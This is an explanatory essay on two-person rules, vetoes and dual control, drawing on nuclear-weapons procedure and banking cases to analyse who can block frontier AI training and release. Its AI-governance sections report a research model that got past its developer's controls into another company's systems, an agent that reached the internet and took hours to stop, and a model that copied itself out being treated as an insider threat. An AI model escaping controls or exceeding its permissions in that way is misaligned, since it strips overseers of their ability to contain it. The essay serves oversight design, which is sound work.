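# Two-person rules and veto authority over frontier AI models

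## Release decisions and the powers to block them

A two-person rule bars anyone from carrying out a dangerous step alone. A veto is the power to block a step that others want to take. Crews who handle nuclear weapons work under two-person rules, banks apply something similar to large payments, and company boards can block some of what their executives want to do. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also take steps that may be dangerous when they train stronger models, let their staff use them and sell access to them. These companies and the governments that regulate them face the practical question of who, besides the executive in charge, should be able to block those steps.

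Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Developers' willingness to do this can change with the people in charge, and requiring it takes a written rule and someone with the power to apply it.

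### Safety frameworks

Most of the written rules are in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* gives an early description, in which the developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards at each one, and is prepared to pause development or deployment if those safeguards are missing. Setting them in advance matters because a company with a finished model and a launch date has strong reasons to find that the model falls just below a threshold.

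OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It concerns only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level must also have them during development. Until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards for the Critical level, the framework requires it to "halt further development". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting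 the framework in August 2026, with models at or near the Critical thresholds.

Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but laws now make some of them binding. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow the commitments in it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that wrote a veto into its framework would therefore be legally required to honor it. The fine is small for these companies, though, because California only counts developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue as large, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. New York has a similar law that takes effect at the start of 2027, and the European Union has a code of practice that most leading developers have signed.

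### Where a developer can still say no

The earliest chance to block a model comes before a training run, the period of computation in which a model is built or further trained. A refusal at this point prevents everything that would follow, but it rests on the least evidence, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet and the developer has to reason from smaller ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale.

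Once a run has begun, the developer must decide whether to continue it. This no longer looks like a technical matter, because a model may run code and use software tools during reinforcement learning, and so can do damage before anyone has decided to release it. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model under test got past the company's controls and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded to that incident, and to signs that an upcoming model named Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. By September OpenAI was arguing, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from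 the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, similarly describes risks that now emerge during development.

The next decision point is internal deployment, when the company's own staff and systems use the model. Outsiders see little of this stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats it as a separate stage between research and release. A Japanese news summary of that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists what a model can reach at this stage: the internet, the staff's Slack messages, OpenAI's source code and its internal infrastructure. A safety review of the model and its safeguards comes before each move to the next stage. Developers can reverse a decision to deploy internally. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal deployment of one new model after the model took actions its users had not wanted, then brought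 it back under closer monitoring.

Release means making a model available outside the company, usually through a paid service. Customers send requests to the model, which stays on computers the developer controls. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, block requests, close accounts or withdraw the model, but it cannot undo what customers have already done with the model's answers.

Publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the model, gives up even that much control. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and train it further, including to stop it from refusing dangerous requests, and no one can recall the copies. OpenAI therefore treats publishing the weights as a new decision, even when the model is already on sale, and expects its testers to try retraining the model first, as an attacker would.

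### Five powers

People who say that a safety team "can block" a release may mean different things, depending on what happens when the team objects and when it is silent.

The power to *advise* is a right to be heard, but the person in charge may go ahead regardless. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews test results and recommends safeguards, has only this power. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can make it without the group, which, under the framework, cannot "filibuster".

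*Joint consent* means that a step needs the active agreement of two or more people. Each of them can prevent it by doing nothing.

A *veto* also lets one person prevent a step, but the holder has to act. If the holder is silent, absent or uninformed, the step goes ahead.

*Delay until a condition is met* blocks a step until a stated test is passed. The holder can then no longer block the step, so most of the power lies with whoever writes the condition and whoever judges whether it has been met. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow work on Astra, and expand testing before any release, until it had the right safeguards in place. "The right safeguards" is a loose condition, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit for AI standards, made a related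 complaint to Fortune (2026) about that summer's slowdowns, asking for pacing that outsiders can predict and verify instead of ad hoc decisions.

*Stop authority* is the power to halt an activity without first getting permission. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August 2026, the most serious alerts go to staff on call, who should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Stop authority is of little use without a fast way to halt the activity. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that OpenAI needed two and a half hours in September to halt an agent (a model acting on its own through software tools) that had reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that now cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop.

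A hypothetical release shows how much these powers differ. A developer plans to open a new model to paying customers on a Tuesday. The Friday before, its head of safety testing finds that the model can break into some of the test servers, and that the filter meant to block requests for such attacks catches 88 percent of them. She wants to raise that to 95 percent first, which would take three weeks, but the chief executive thinks 88 percent is enough.

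| Her power | If she objects | If she is on leave and out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advising | The chief executive reads her memo and releases the model on Tuesday. | Release on Tuesday, with no memo. |
| Joint consent | She does not sign, so there is no release. | No release until she returns and signs. |
| Veto | She blocks the release. | Release on Tuesday. |
| Delay until the filter catches 95 percent | Release after three weeks, even if she has found something else to worry about. | The same, provided that someone else runs the test. |
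| Stop authority | Release on Tuesday. On Thursday she sees customers breaking into real servers and shuts off access within minutes. | Release on Tuesday. The break-ins go on until another person with the authority notices. |

Joint consent and a veto give the same result when the person who holds the power is at her desk. When she is away, joint consent blocks the release and a veto does not. A chief executive could therefore get round a veto by scheduling the decision for her holiday, or by keeping the test results from her. Getting round joint consent would require forging her signature or changing the rules. The table also leaves out restart authority, the power to lift a stop or a veto. If the chief executive holds that authority, a veto may delay the release by only an afternoon.

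### Two errors

The example assumes that she is right. If the model broke into the test servers only because they ran outdated software, and would fail against almost any real target, her three-week delay would be a mistake. Every approval system can err by letting an unsafe step through (a wrongful go-ahead) or by blocking a safe one (a wrongful stop). Making it easier to say no reduces wrongful go-aheads but adds wrongful stops. The size of both effects depends on how many people can block a step and how often each of them errs.

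The harm from a wrong decision depends on what is being released. Wrongly approving the publication of weights is permanent, while a developer can correct a wrongful block by publishing a month later. That is a good reason to make publication the easiest step to block. The choice is less clear-cut for a paid service. The developer can withdraw a model that turns out to be unsafe, which limits the harm from a wrongful approval, and a wrongful block loses revenue and keeps a useful tool from customers, including people who defend computer systems against attack. Blocking may also add little safety if a rival is already selling something equally dangerous. In its framework, OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards in such a case, provided that it says so publicly, that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and that it stays more protective than the rival.

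Wrongly blocking a model from internal use delays staff and removes one way the developer learns how the model behaves in real work. Wrongly allowing internal use puts a misbehaving model in contact with the company's own code and possibly with the systems meant to monitor it. During training, the harm from a wrongful stop depends mostly on its length. Pausing one job for half an hour over a false alarm does little harm, but holding back a whole class of work for weeks does much more. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought great cost and delay to frontier research. Some of the delayed work appears to have been safety research, because the company chose to move safety and alignment jobs to the new, more secure systems first. A wrongful go-ahead before a training run starts is usually the easiest to correct, since the developer can still stop the run later if someone is monitoring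 it and has the means to stop it.

A framework can favour wrongly stopping a model over wrongly approving it, or the reverse, without mentioning either error. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, records that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to Astra, imposing stricter controls because it could not exclude Critical capability. That policy accepts some wrongful stops in exchange for fewer wrongful approvals, while requiring proof of danger before anyone may object would do the reverse.

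### Three threats

Arguments about who should hold these powers often go astray because the people arguing have different dangers in mind.

One threat is a malicious insider, such as an employee who copies the weights to sell them or switches off a monitor. Stealing the weights can be as irreversible as publishing them, and a release veto can't prevent it because the thief never asks for approval. Access controls help, and OpenAI lists approval by more than one party among the protections for its unreleased weights. Developers that sign the European code must also defend against insiders, and Kodama and Chen note that the code counts a model that copies itself out of the company as an insider threat.

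Honest mistakes are a different problem, because everyone wants the right outcome but someone misreads a result or, as in the invented case, tests against the wrong software. A second person can catch the mistake if she looks at the raw results, but she will probably repeat it if she reads only the first person's summary.

A chief executive with accurate test results and legitimate authority can still decide wrongly, perhaps because a competitor launches next week. More checking will not help, since nobody disputes the facts. Only someone whom the chief executive cannot overrule or replace can block the decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, so the group may well catch an error in a test report but cannot restrain a chief executive who is set on releasing. Board powers at OpenAI, and the trustees who elect some of Anthropic's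 directors, might provide that restraint. Whoever holds a veto can also judge badly, usually by blocking releases that should go ahead.

Each rule from other fields addresses only some of these threats. Two-person rules and their banking equivalents work mainly against insiders and mistakes in hands-on tasks. They don't stop a properly authorised release, because both people will carry out the order. A board veto can block that order, but the board will never see an engineer who copies the weights. Stop authority can limit the harm from any of the three, but only after someone notices a problem.

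## The two-person rule in nuclear weapons work

The two-person rule is best known from nuclear weapons work. The American armed forces call their version the two-person concept and have published much of its text. The more general term is two-person integrity, which means that no one may be alone with a critical object or task and that each person present must be able to spot a wrong act by the other.

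It is easy to forget that a two-person rule requires people to understand the task as well as be present. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* leaves this out of its one-line definition, which only bars a lone individual from having unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, and to understand the task well enough to notice an error or an unauthorised step. The manual also limits the number of people to the minimum the operation needs, rather than treating extra people as added safety.

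### Why two people are not enough

The U.S. Air Force applies the rule in "no-lone zones", areas around weapons and certain components where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires each team member to be certified as personally reliable, know the task's safety requirements, have completed the training, be assigned to the task, and be able to detect a wrong act promptly.

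Suppose a technician is replacing a part in a missile's guidance system while a guard with full clearance watches. Both are trustworthy, but they do not satisfy the two-person rule because the guard would not recognize the error if the technician connected the wrong cable.

Several smaller provisions close similar gaps. Two people who hold only interim certificates cannot form a team. The guard who controls entry to a zone cannot serve as the second person for someone inside it. An unqualified visitor, such as a plumber, needs an escort of two qualified people who must be able to recognise a wrong act.

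Any team member who sees a wrong procedure must also take immediate steps to stop it and then report it. One person can therefore stop work that requires two people to proceed.

The Air Force counts it as a violation if a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, whether or not they did. But a team member may go briefly out of sight, for instance into a lavatory inside the zone, if nothing in there gives access to the weapon. The Air Force can also leave components unattended in a vault behind two locks that no single person can open. This is closer to dual control, in which two authorised people must each act but need not watch each other.

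People may depart from the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens someone's safety or the security of the weapon, but they must report the event afterwards. Exercises of war plans do not count as emergencies. Even in an emergency, the Department of Defense forbids anyone to fire or drop a nuclear weapon for use without a valid, authenticated order.

The U.S. Air Force has become more modest about what the two-person rule achieves. *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) described the rule's purpose as making sure that a lone individual "cannot" perform a wrong act. Its 2020 replacement aims to "minimize and detect opportunities" for one. The newer wording seems more accurate, since two people can miss the same thing or agree to do wrong.

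### Screening for reliability

Collusion can defeat a two-person rule, and the armed forces try to reduce that risk by choosing people carefully. In the Personnel Reliability Program, "controlled" positions require a Secret clearance and "critical" ones require Top Secret, according to ClearanceJobs (2025), a site for people with security clearances. Screening continues after appointment. The Mobility Forum's *Safe, Secure, and Reliable* quotes an Air Force manual that presents background investigations and continuous evaluation as protection against insider threats. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020) lists the qualities commanders look for, including integrity, trustworthiness and loyalty to the United States.

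Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article about missile crews, explains that the programme removes both people who might launch without an order and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. The Air Force therefore selects the second person in a launch crew partly for willingness to carry out a valid order. That makes sense for a deterrent, which depends on adversaries believing that the weapons will work.

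### A Minuteman launch order

Crews for the Minuteman III, the American land-based intercontinental missile, work in pairs on 24-hour shifts, 60 feet underground (Stars and Stripes, 2025). *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes most of the current launch sequence. Some physical details below come from older launch centres.

1. The president proves his identity to a military command centre with a code from a card, and gives the order. The centre converts it into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles. It can send this within a minute.
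2. Each launch crew checks that the message is real. The officers open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. In the older centres the safe had two locks, one for each officer, so neither could reach the cards or the launch keys alone. If the codes did not match, the crew had to ask for the message again and could not turn the keys.
3. The officers enter the number of the strike plan, which gives the missiles their targets (in peacetime they point at the open ocean), and unlock the missiles with the codes in the message.
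4. They insert the launch keys and count down. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, about the preserved Delta One launch centre, describes the commander calling out each character of the code and the deputy repeating it.
5. They turn their keys at the same moment. At Delta One the two switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not reach both. Wiese describes a later arrangement with one key and three other switches, which the crew must turn simultaneously. That takes all four of the officers' hands.
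6. This counts as one "vote" to launch. The missiles need a second vote, which comes from another crew underground or from an airborne command post.

Only the last step depends on another crew's decision to turn keys. Before that, the two officers check each other, and either can prevent their crew's vote by doing nothing. The requirement between crews is much weaker. A squadron has 50 missiles and five crews of two, and votes from any two crews are enough to launch. Knight-Boyle notes that the launch would go ahead even if six of the ten officers refused. This is true if the six make up three complete crews, because the other two crews can still vote. Preventing the launch from underground would take a refusal in at least four of the five crews.

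A rough calculation shows how far the design favours launching. If each officer independently had a 10 percent chance of refusing, a crew would vote to launch with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the chance that at least two of the five crews would vote to launch would be about 99.4 percent. If all five had to vote, it would be about 35 percent. Real refusals would not be independent, because the crews would all have received the same order. The calculation also leaves out the airborne post, which could supply a vote.

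The Air Force intends this arrangement. Wiese reports that requiring two votes stops one crew from launching on its own, while accepting any two votes lets other crews override one that tries to block an authorised launch. The Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* calls this tension the "usability paradox": the weapons must be usable enough to deter an enemy but not so usable that one person or a mechanical fault can set them off.

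### Minot, 2007

At the end of August 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads nearly 1,500 miles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana without its crew knowing. The bomber was supposed to carry cruise missiles whose warheads technicians had removed. The missiles travelled in sets of six, each set on a pylon under one of the bomber's wings.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the error to a late change. Maintenance staff at Minot substituted one pylon for another and recorded the change in the movement plan, but not in the documents crews used for their daily work. Those documents still listed the original pylon, whose missiles still contained their warheads.

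Procedure required four separate groups to catch this error. The crew that opened the storage building should have checked every weapon inside before any other work began, which takes about 45 minutes. The crew that towed the pylon should then have verified its payload, followed by the aircraft's crew chief and finally the aircrew. None of them did so properly. Baker (2007), in *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*, adds that Minot's control centre failed to look up the pylon in a database, and that the B-52's navigator checked only the harmless missiles under the right wing and not those under the left.

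Crews did much of this work, so a shortage of people was not the problem. They probably believed that they were handling missiles without warheads, so they saw little reason to look. The Board thought this might be part of the explanation, but not all of it. The checklist was the same whatever the missile contained, and some other crews the Board interviewed did not take the instruction to "verify" the payload to mean physically looking at it.

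The procedures had also weakened over the years, and inspections had missed the changes. To save time, the towing crew routinely hooked up the trailer during the first inspection. Staff had once marked harmless pylons with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but by 2007 Minot used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had stopped requiring each crew handing over a bomber weapon to check its serial number and sign for it, although it kept that rule for the warheads of land-based missiles.

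The receiving crew at Barksdale found the error by following the inspection procedure. The Air Force relieved three commanders, and the Board recommended bringing back the signed serial-number check and storing nuclear weapons apart from harmless ones. The serial-number check seems more instructive because it makes each crew read something off the weapon itself, whereas a worksheet listing the wrong pylon will mislead the second reader as easily as the first.

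### An order from the president

At Minot, people failed to follow the rules. The president's authority over nuclear weapons shows a different limit of the two-person rule, because everyone can follow the rules and still carry out a disastrous decision.

The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, he needs no one's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, takes part in the discussion but is not in the chain of command for a launch. The crews who receive the order check that it is authentic and that they are carrying it out correctly. It is not their job to judge whether the order is wise, and they have no way to do so.

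The military has some room to resist. Service members must refuse an illegal order, and under the laws of armed conflict a strike must be necessary, proportionate and aimed at legitimate targets. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning to order a strike, the officer receiving the call should ask for more information rather than simply refuse. Officials would convene a conference, and their questions would slow things down. The Congressional Research Service likewise expects doubts about legality to lead to discussion and a modified order more often than to a refusal. In the terms used for a model release, the president's officers can advise and delay, but they can block an order only if it is illegal, so a legal but foolish order would probably get through.

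The usual defence of the president's sole authority is speed. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and detection and communication might leave the president less than ten to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites an estimate by Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, that Minuteman missiles would fire two minutes after an order and that nobody could reverse it. People now worry about presidents having this authority, but Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, recalls that President Truman took it to limit what his generals could do.

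The need for speed is a much weaker argument against requiring a second person's consent when the United States would be striking first, because no missile is incoming and the president would have time to seek that consent. Members of Congress have introduced bills to restrict first use, including one in 2025, but Dumbacher reports that few colleagues have signed on. Dumbacher also observes that earlier safeguards aimed to prevent an unauthorised launch, whereas reformers now want to prevent an unwise one. Adding more keys in the launch centre would do little to prevent an unwise launch, because the people holding them would still be carrying out an order.

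### The submarine B-59

The best-known story of an officer blocking a nuclear launch on its merits comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American forces were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo. In the usual telling, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire it, and the political officer agreed. Firing also required the consent of Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, and he refused.

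The evidence for this version is weaker than its fame suggests. Arkhipov gave his own account at a conference in Moscow in 1997, 35 years later, and the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has released it. He described searchlights from an American aircraft blinding the captain, Savitsky, on the submarine's bridge. Arkhipov feared that Savitsky might instinctively order an emergency dive, after which nobody aboard would have stopped to ask whether the aircraft was firing at the submarine or only around it. This account of a captain in shock who might mistake a warning for an attack differs considerably from the story of a vote among three officers.

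The National Security Archive reads Arkhipov as confirming only "implicitly" that the captain could have used the torpedo. On a related page, it notes that he played down both his own part and how close Savitsky came to using it. History News Network's *Newly Translated Documents Give Fuller Picture of Nuclear Danger* is more definite, describing the captain as panicking and coming close to a launch. Dramatised versions have gone further still, and the National Security Archive (2012) repeated a newspaper critic's description of one television re-enactment as "overheated". The danger aboard B-59 seems to have been real, but it is much less certain that the rules required three officers to agree.

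Arkhipov could have mattered in either version. If his consent was necessary, he had a veto and used it on a question of judgement. If he only helped a frightened captain calm down, he was an adviser the captain was willing to hear. It would be unwise to design an approval system around this case without knowing which version is true.

### What carries over to a model release

The nuclear rule suits hands-on work at an AI developer, such as copying a model's weights or changing a safety filter, because these tasks have a correct procedure and a second engineer can see when the first departs from it. The requirement to understand the task matters as much here as in a missile silo. An engineer who can't read the code can't tell whether a colleague's change to the filter is correct, just as a guard watching work on a cable can't spot a mistake if he doesn't understand the work.

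The Minot incident suggests a check for the day of a release. Someone should confirm, from the files on the servers, that the model about to go live is the version the safety team tested and that its filter is running. The launch plan is not good enough evidence, because the mistake may be in the plan itself. The wording of the emergency exception is also worth copying. A developer could let staff shut down a dangerous system without a second approval, while stating in advance that a competitor's announcement or a missed launch date is not an emergency.

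Two-person integrity works when there is a right way to do the task and both people know it. Air Force crews, for example, must perform the critical procedures exactly as written. The decision to release a model is different. In the earlier example, the chief executive and the head of safety testing disagreed about how much risk to accept, so a second engineer watching the launch would have had no error to catch.

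Two features of the nuclear system would do harm if a company copied them into its release decisions. The first is screening for willingness to carry out orders, because a reviewer who will always sign a properly authorised release is no safeguard when the authorised decision is wrong. The second is the voting rule, because if any two approvals out of five were enough, a chief executive could release a model over the objections of three reviewers.

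The case for letting one person decide is also weaker for a model release than for a nuclear launch. A president facing incoming missiles may have less than ten minutes to decide. A developer usually chooses its own release date, so it is more like a president considering a first strike, who has time to ask for someone else's consent.

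## Dual control in banks and over model weights

A nuclear crew works side by side so that each person can watch the other. Banks handle too many payments for that, so they split each payment into steps done by different people, who may never meet.

The names for these arrangements overlap. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for supervising banks, uses "four-eyes principle" as a heading for segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. A bank that follows the principle could be doing any of these, and they protect against different things.

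*Dual control* requires two authorised people to act separately to complete a transaction or gain access, as with the Air Force's two-lock vaults. BankersOnline's *Defining Internal Controls* (2006) describes a bank vault where one employee has the key and another has the combination, so neither can reach the cash alone.

*Separation of duties*, which supervisors usually call segregation, means dividing a process so that nobody can both start a transaction and approve, record or check it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, tells bank examiners in its handbook *Internal Control* (2001) that nobody who authorises or records transactions should also hold the assets. In a bank's investment department, examiners expect different people to carry out trades, approve them, have access to the records and reconcile the accounts,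 which means comparing two records of the same transactions and explaining any differences.

Both arrangements require less of the second person than two-person integrity does. A member of a weapons crew must watch the task and know it well enough to spot a wrong act, but the employee with the vault combination does not have to know why a colleague wants the cash or stay to see how much he takes.

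Dual control has an advantage over simply having two people present. Under "dual presence", two employees go to a cash machine together, but the lock doesn't require both of them. Susann Kunz, a consultant quoted in BankersOnline's *ATM Vault Internal Controls*, opposes this practice, arguing that it protects neither the bank nor its staff. If one employee can open the machine alone, the rule works only as long as that employee chooses to wait for the other.

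### One payment, four people

Suppose a manufacturer tells its bank to send $40 million to a supplier. The details vary between banks, but a well-run one might divide the work like this.

| Person | What this person does | What this person cannot do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First clerk | Types in the amount and the supplier's account number | Send the payment |
| Second clerk | Compares the entry with the manufacturer's instruction, and telephones the manufacturer on a number already in the bank's files | Change the entry |
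| Manager | Releases the payment | Create or change a payment |
| Accountant in another department | The next morning, compares the bank's books with the record of money that actually left | Send, change or cancel a payment |

The second clerk has to send the entry back even to fix a typing error. If he could edit it himself, he could replace the supplier's account number with his own, and the manager would see an entry that appeared to have passed its check.

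Each person catches different problems. If the first clerk mistypes the amount as $400 million, the second should notice. If she invents a payment to her brother's company, he will find no matching customer instruction. But if the two clerks are working together, the manager sees an entry that looks properly checked. The accountant may also miss the theft, because the books correctly show the money leaving, and it might take a call from the manufacturer to expose it. The accountant's check is better at finding payments that the books omit or misstate, and it always comes too late to prevent them.

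Another OCC precaution is to require people in sensitive positions to be away for two consecutive weeks each year. Some frauds need daily upkeep, such as moving a loss between accounts before anyone reconciles them, and these tend to be discovered when someone else does the job.

### Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 because of one trader, Nick Leeson. He joined its Singapore futures subsidiary in 1992 as general manager and head trader. He also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for trades, so in the payment example he would have been both the first clerk and the accountant.

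Leeson was authorised to make low-risk profits from small price differences between the exchanges in Singapore and Osaka. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) reports that he instead bet on the direction of Japanese shares and bonds, put the losses in secret accounts, and used his control of the back office to falsify the number and details of his trades. Kenneth Clarke, the British finance minister, presented the official inquiry's findings to Parliament that July. According to Hansard (1995), the parliamentary record, the hidden losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, then reached £827 million when the bank collapsed. Closing Leeson's remaining positions brought the total to £927 million. The whole group had capital of about £350 million.

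In August 1994 Barings' internal auditors warned of an "excessive concentration of powers" in Leeson's hands, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported, and recommended taking the back office away from him, but Barings did not do so. The Reserve Bank of Australia thought that the loss at the end of 1994 might not have been enough to bring down Barings, so a new head of the back office who found the secret accounts that autumn could well have saved it.

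Barings is the standard argument for separation of duties, and a good one. But the bank did have some separation, because Leeson had to ask London for the money to cover his losses. Having someone else send the money is a safeguard only if that person asks what it is for, and London sent it without independently checking Leeson's requests or comparing them with any known trades. Managers in London seem to have believed they were lending to clients, yet they did not ask why they had apparently lent more than £300 million against only £31 million of collateral, or how a supposedly low-risk business could, at one point, bring in over 60 percent of the revenue from the bank's worldwide derivatives operations.

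### Citibank and Revlon

Citibank's August 2020 mistake is harder to reconcile with trust in multiple approvals, because three honest people approved the payment. Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan from a group of lenders to Revlon, the cosmetics company, and meant to pass on $7.8 million of interest. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *No $500M Windfall for Lenders in Mistaken Wire Transfer Case* (2022), the bank instead sent the lenders more than $900 million of its own money.

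In his 2021 ruling, Judge Jesse Furman of the federal court in New York described what Citibank called its "six-eye" procedure. A maker entered the payment, a checker reviewed it and an approver gave final consent. The maker and checker worked for a contractor in India, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware.

Some lenders were changing their part in the loan that day, and the easiest way to handle this in Citibank's software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. The software would then pay all the lenders their interest. To keep the principal from going out as well, staff had to direct it to a "wash account", an internal account that kept the money in the bank. Citibank's instructions required them to enter that account in three fields, "front", "fund" and "principal", but the maker filled in only "principal".

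He believed this was enough to keep the principal inside the bank. The checker saw the wash account in the "principal" field and believed the same. So did the approver, who replied that the principal was going to the wash account. The software then warned that money would leave the bank, but it didn't show how much, and the interest was supposed to leave.

The second and third approvals added little to the first because all three people misunderstood the screen in the same way. None of them knew the software well enough to notice the error, so they would have failed the American armed forces' test for a two-person team. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have let the payment through too. Comparing the total about to leave the bank with the $7.8 million of interest might have stopped it, because even someone who didn't know what "front" and "fund" meant would have seen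 that something was wrong.

Citibank's staff found the error in a routine review the next day, after the lenders had received the money. Some lenders returned it and others refused. Furman ruled that those who refused could keep it, under a doctrine that protects creditors who are paid money they are owed and have no notice that the payment was a mistake. An appeals court vacated his ruling in September 2022, and the lenders had to return about $500 million. The later check worked as intended, but recovering the money still took two years.

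### When two people cheat together

Dual control stops a thief only if the colleague he needs would refuse to help. Experiments suggest that a colleague's willingness to help depends heavily on who stands to gain.

Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi (2015) studied pairs who could make money by lying together. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* describes their design, in which two players who could not see each other each rolled a die in private. The first reported a number, and the second learned that number before reporting one. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros; otherwise neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds, and a computer chose one at random to pay out.

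Honest pairs would match about 17 percent of the time, but Weisel and Shalvi's pairs reported a match about 82 percent of the time. People who rolled and reported both numbers alone claimed a match about 55 percent of the time, so many of them cheated, but pairs cheated more. When a lie benefited only the other player, reported matches fell to about 42 percent. *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty* reports that a later team repeated the main part of the experiment and confirmed the result, although the effect was smaller.

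*Why people engage in corrupt collaboration* offers one explanation, that people feel torn between being honest and building a reciprocal relationship with a partner. If the first player reports a six, he has done his half of a profitable lie. A second player who truthfully reports a two costs each of them six euros.

Other economists have tested the four-eyes principle against bribery directly. In a typical bribery game, one player can offer money to another, who plays an official and can return the favour at other people's expense. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) found that introducing the principle into such a game increased corruption. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared groups with individuals in China and Germany, and found that groups were more corrupt both when paying bribes and when taking them.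 *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) found that applying the principle to the people offering the bribe made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes over repeated rounds.

A second person did much better when acting as a monitor. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries, some of whom played with a monitor who could detect, report and penalise a bribe. Bribery fell substantially when a monitor was present, which the researchers attribute to players' belief that the monitor would expose them.

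The most likely explanation is that the second person's position matters more than the number of people. Someone who jointly decides on a bribe and shares in it has a reason to go along, unlike a monitor who gets no share and has the power to expose it. The repeated game is harder to explain this way, since the two people on the briber's side presumably still gained together.

The players in these games stood to win only small sums and could not lose a job or go to prison, so the rates of cheating are weak evidence of how often bank staff collude. The results do fit the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's advice that the pay of staff in control functions should not depend on the business lines they oversee.

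Barings shows why that matters even without a conspiracy. Its draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million after setting aside the same amount for bonuses, but Leeson hid losses of £185 million that year. Gordon Brown, then the opposition's finance spokesman, told Parliament that the inquiry had found that senior executives' pay throughout the bank depended heavily on profits from derivatives. The inquiry could not establish whether Leeson had acted alone, but even executives who knew nothing of the fraud had a personal reason not to look too closely at the profits he reported.

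### Access to model weights

An AI developer has to protect its model's weights somewhat as a bank protects its vault, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. A bank can discover a theft by counting its cash, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The developer therefore has to rely more on preventing access and on monitoring what leaves its network.

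The usual safeguard is *multi-party authorisation*, which is dual control applied to computer systems. An employee cannot access the weights until at least one other authorised person approves. OpenAI uses it for unreleased weights. Anthropic described a version in a non-binding plan from October 2024, which appears in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's running log of changes to its safety framework.

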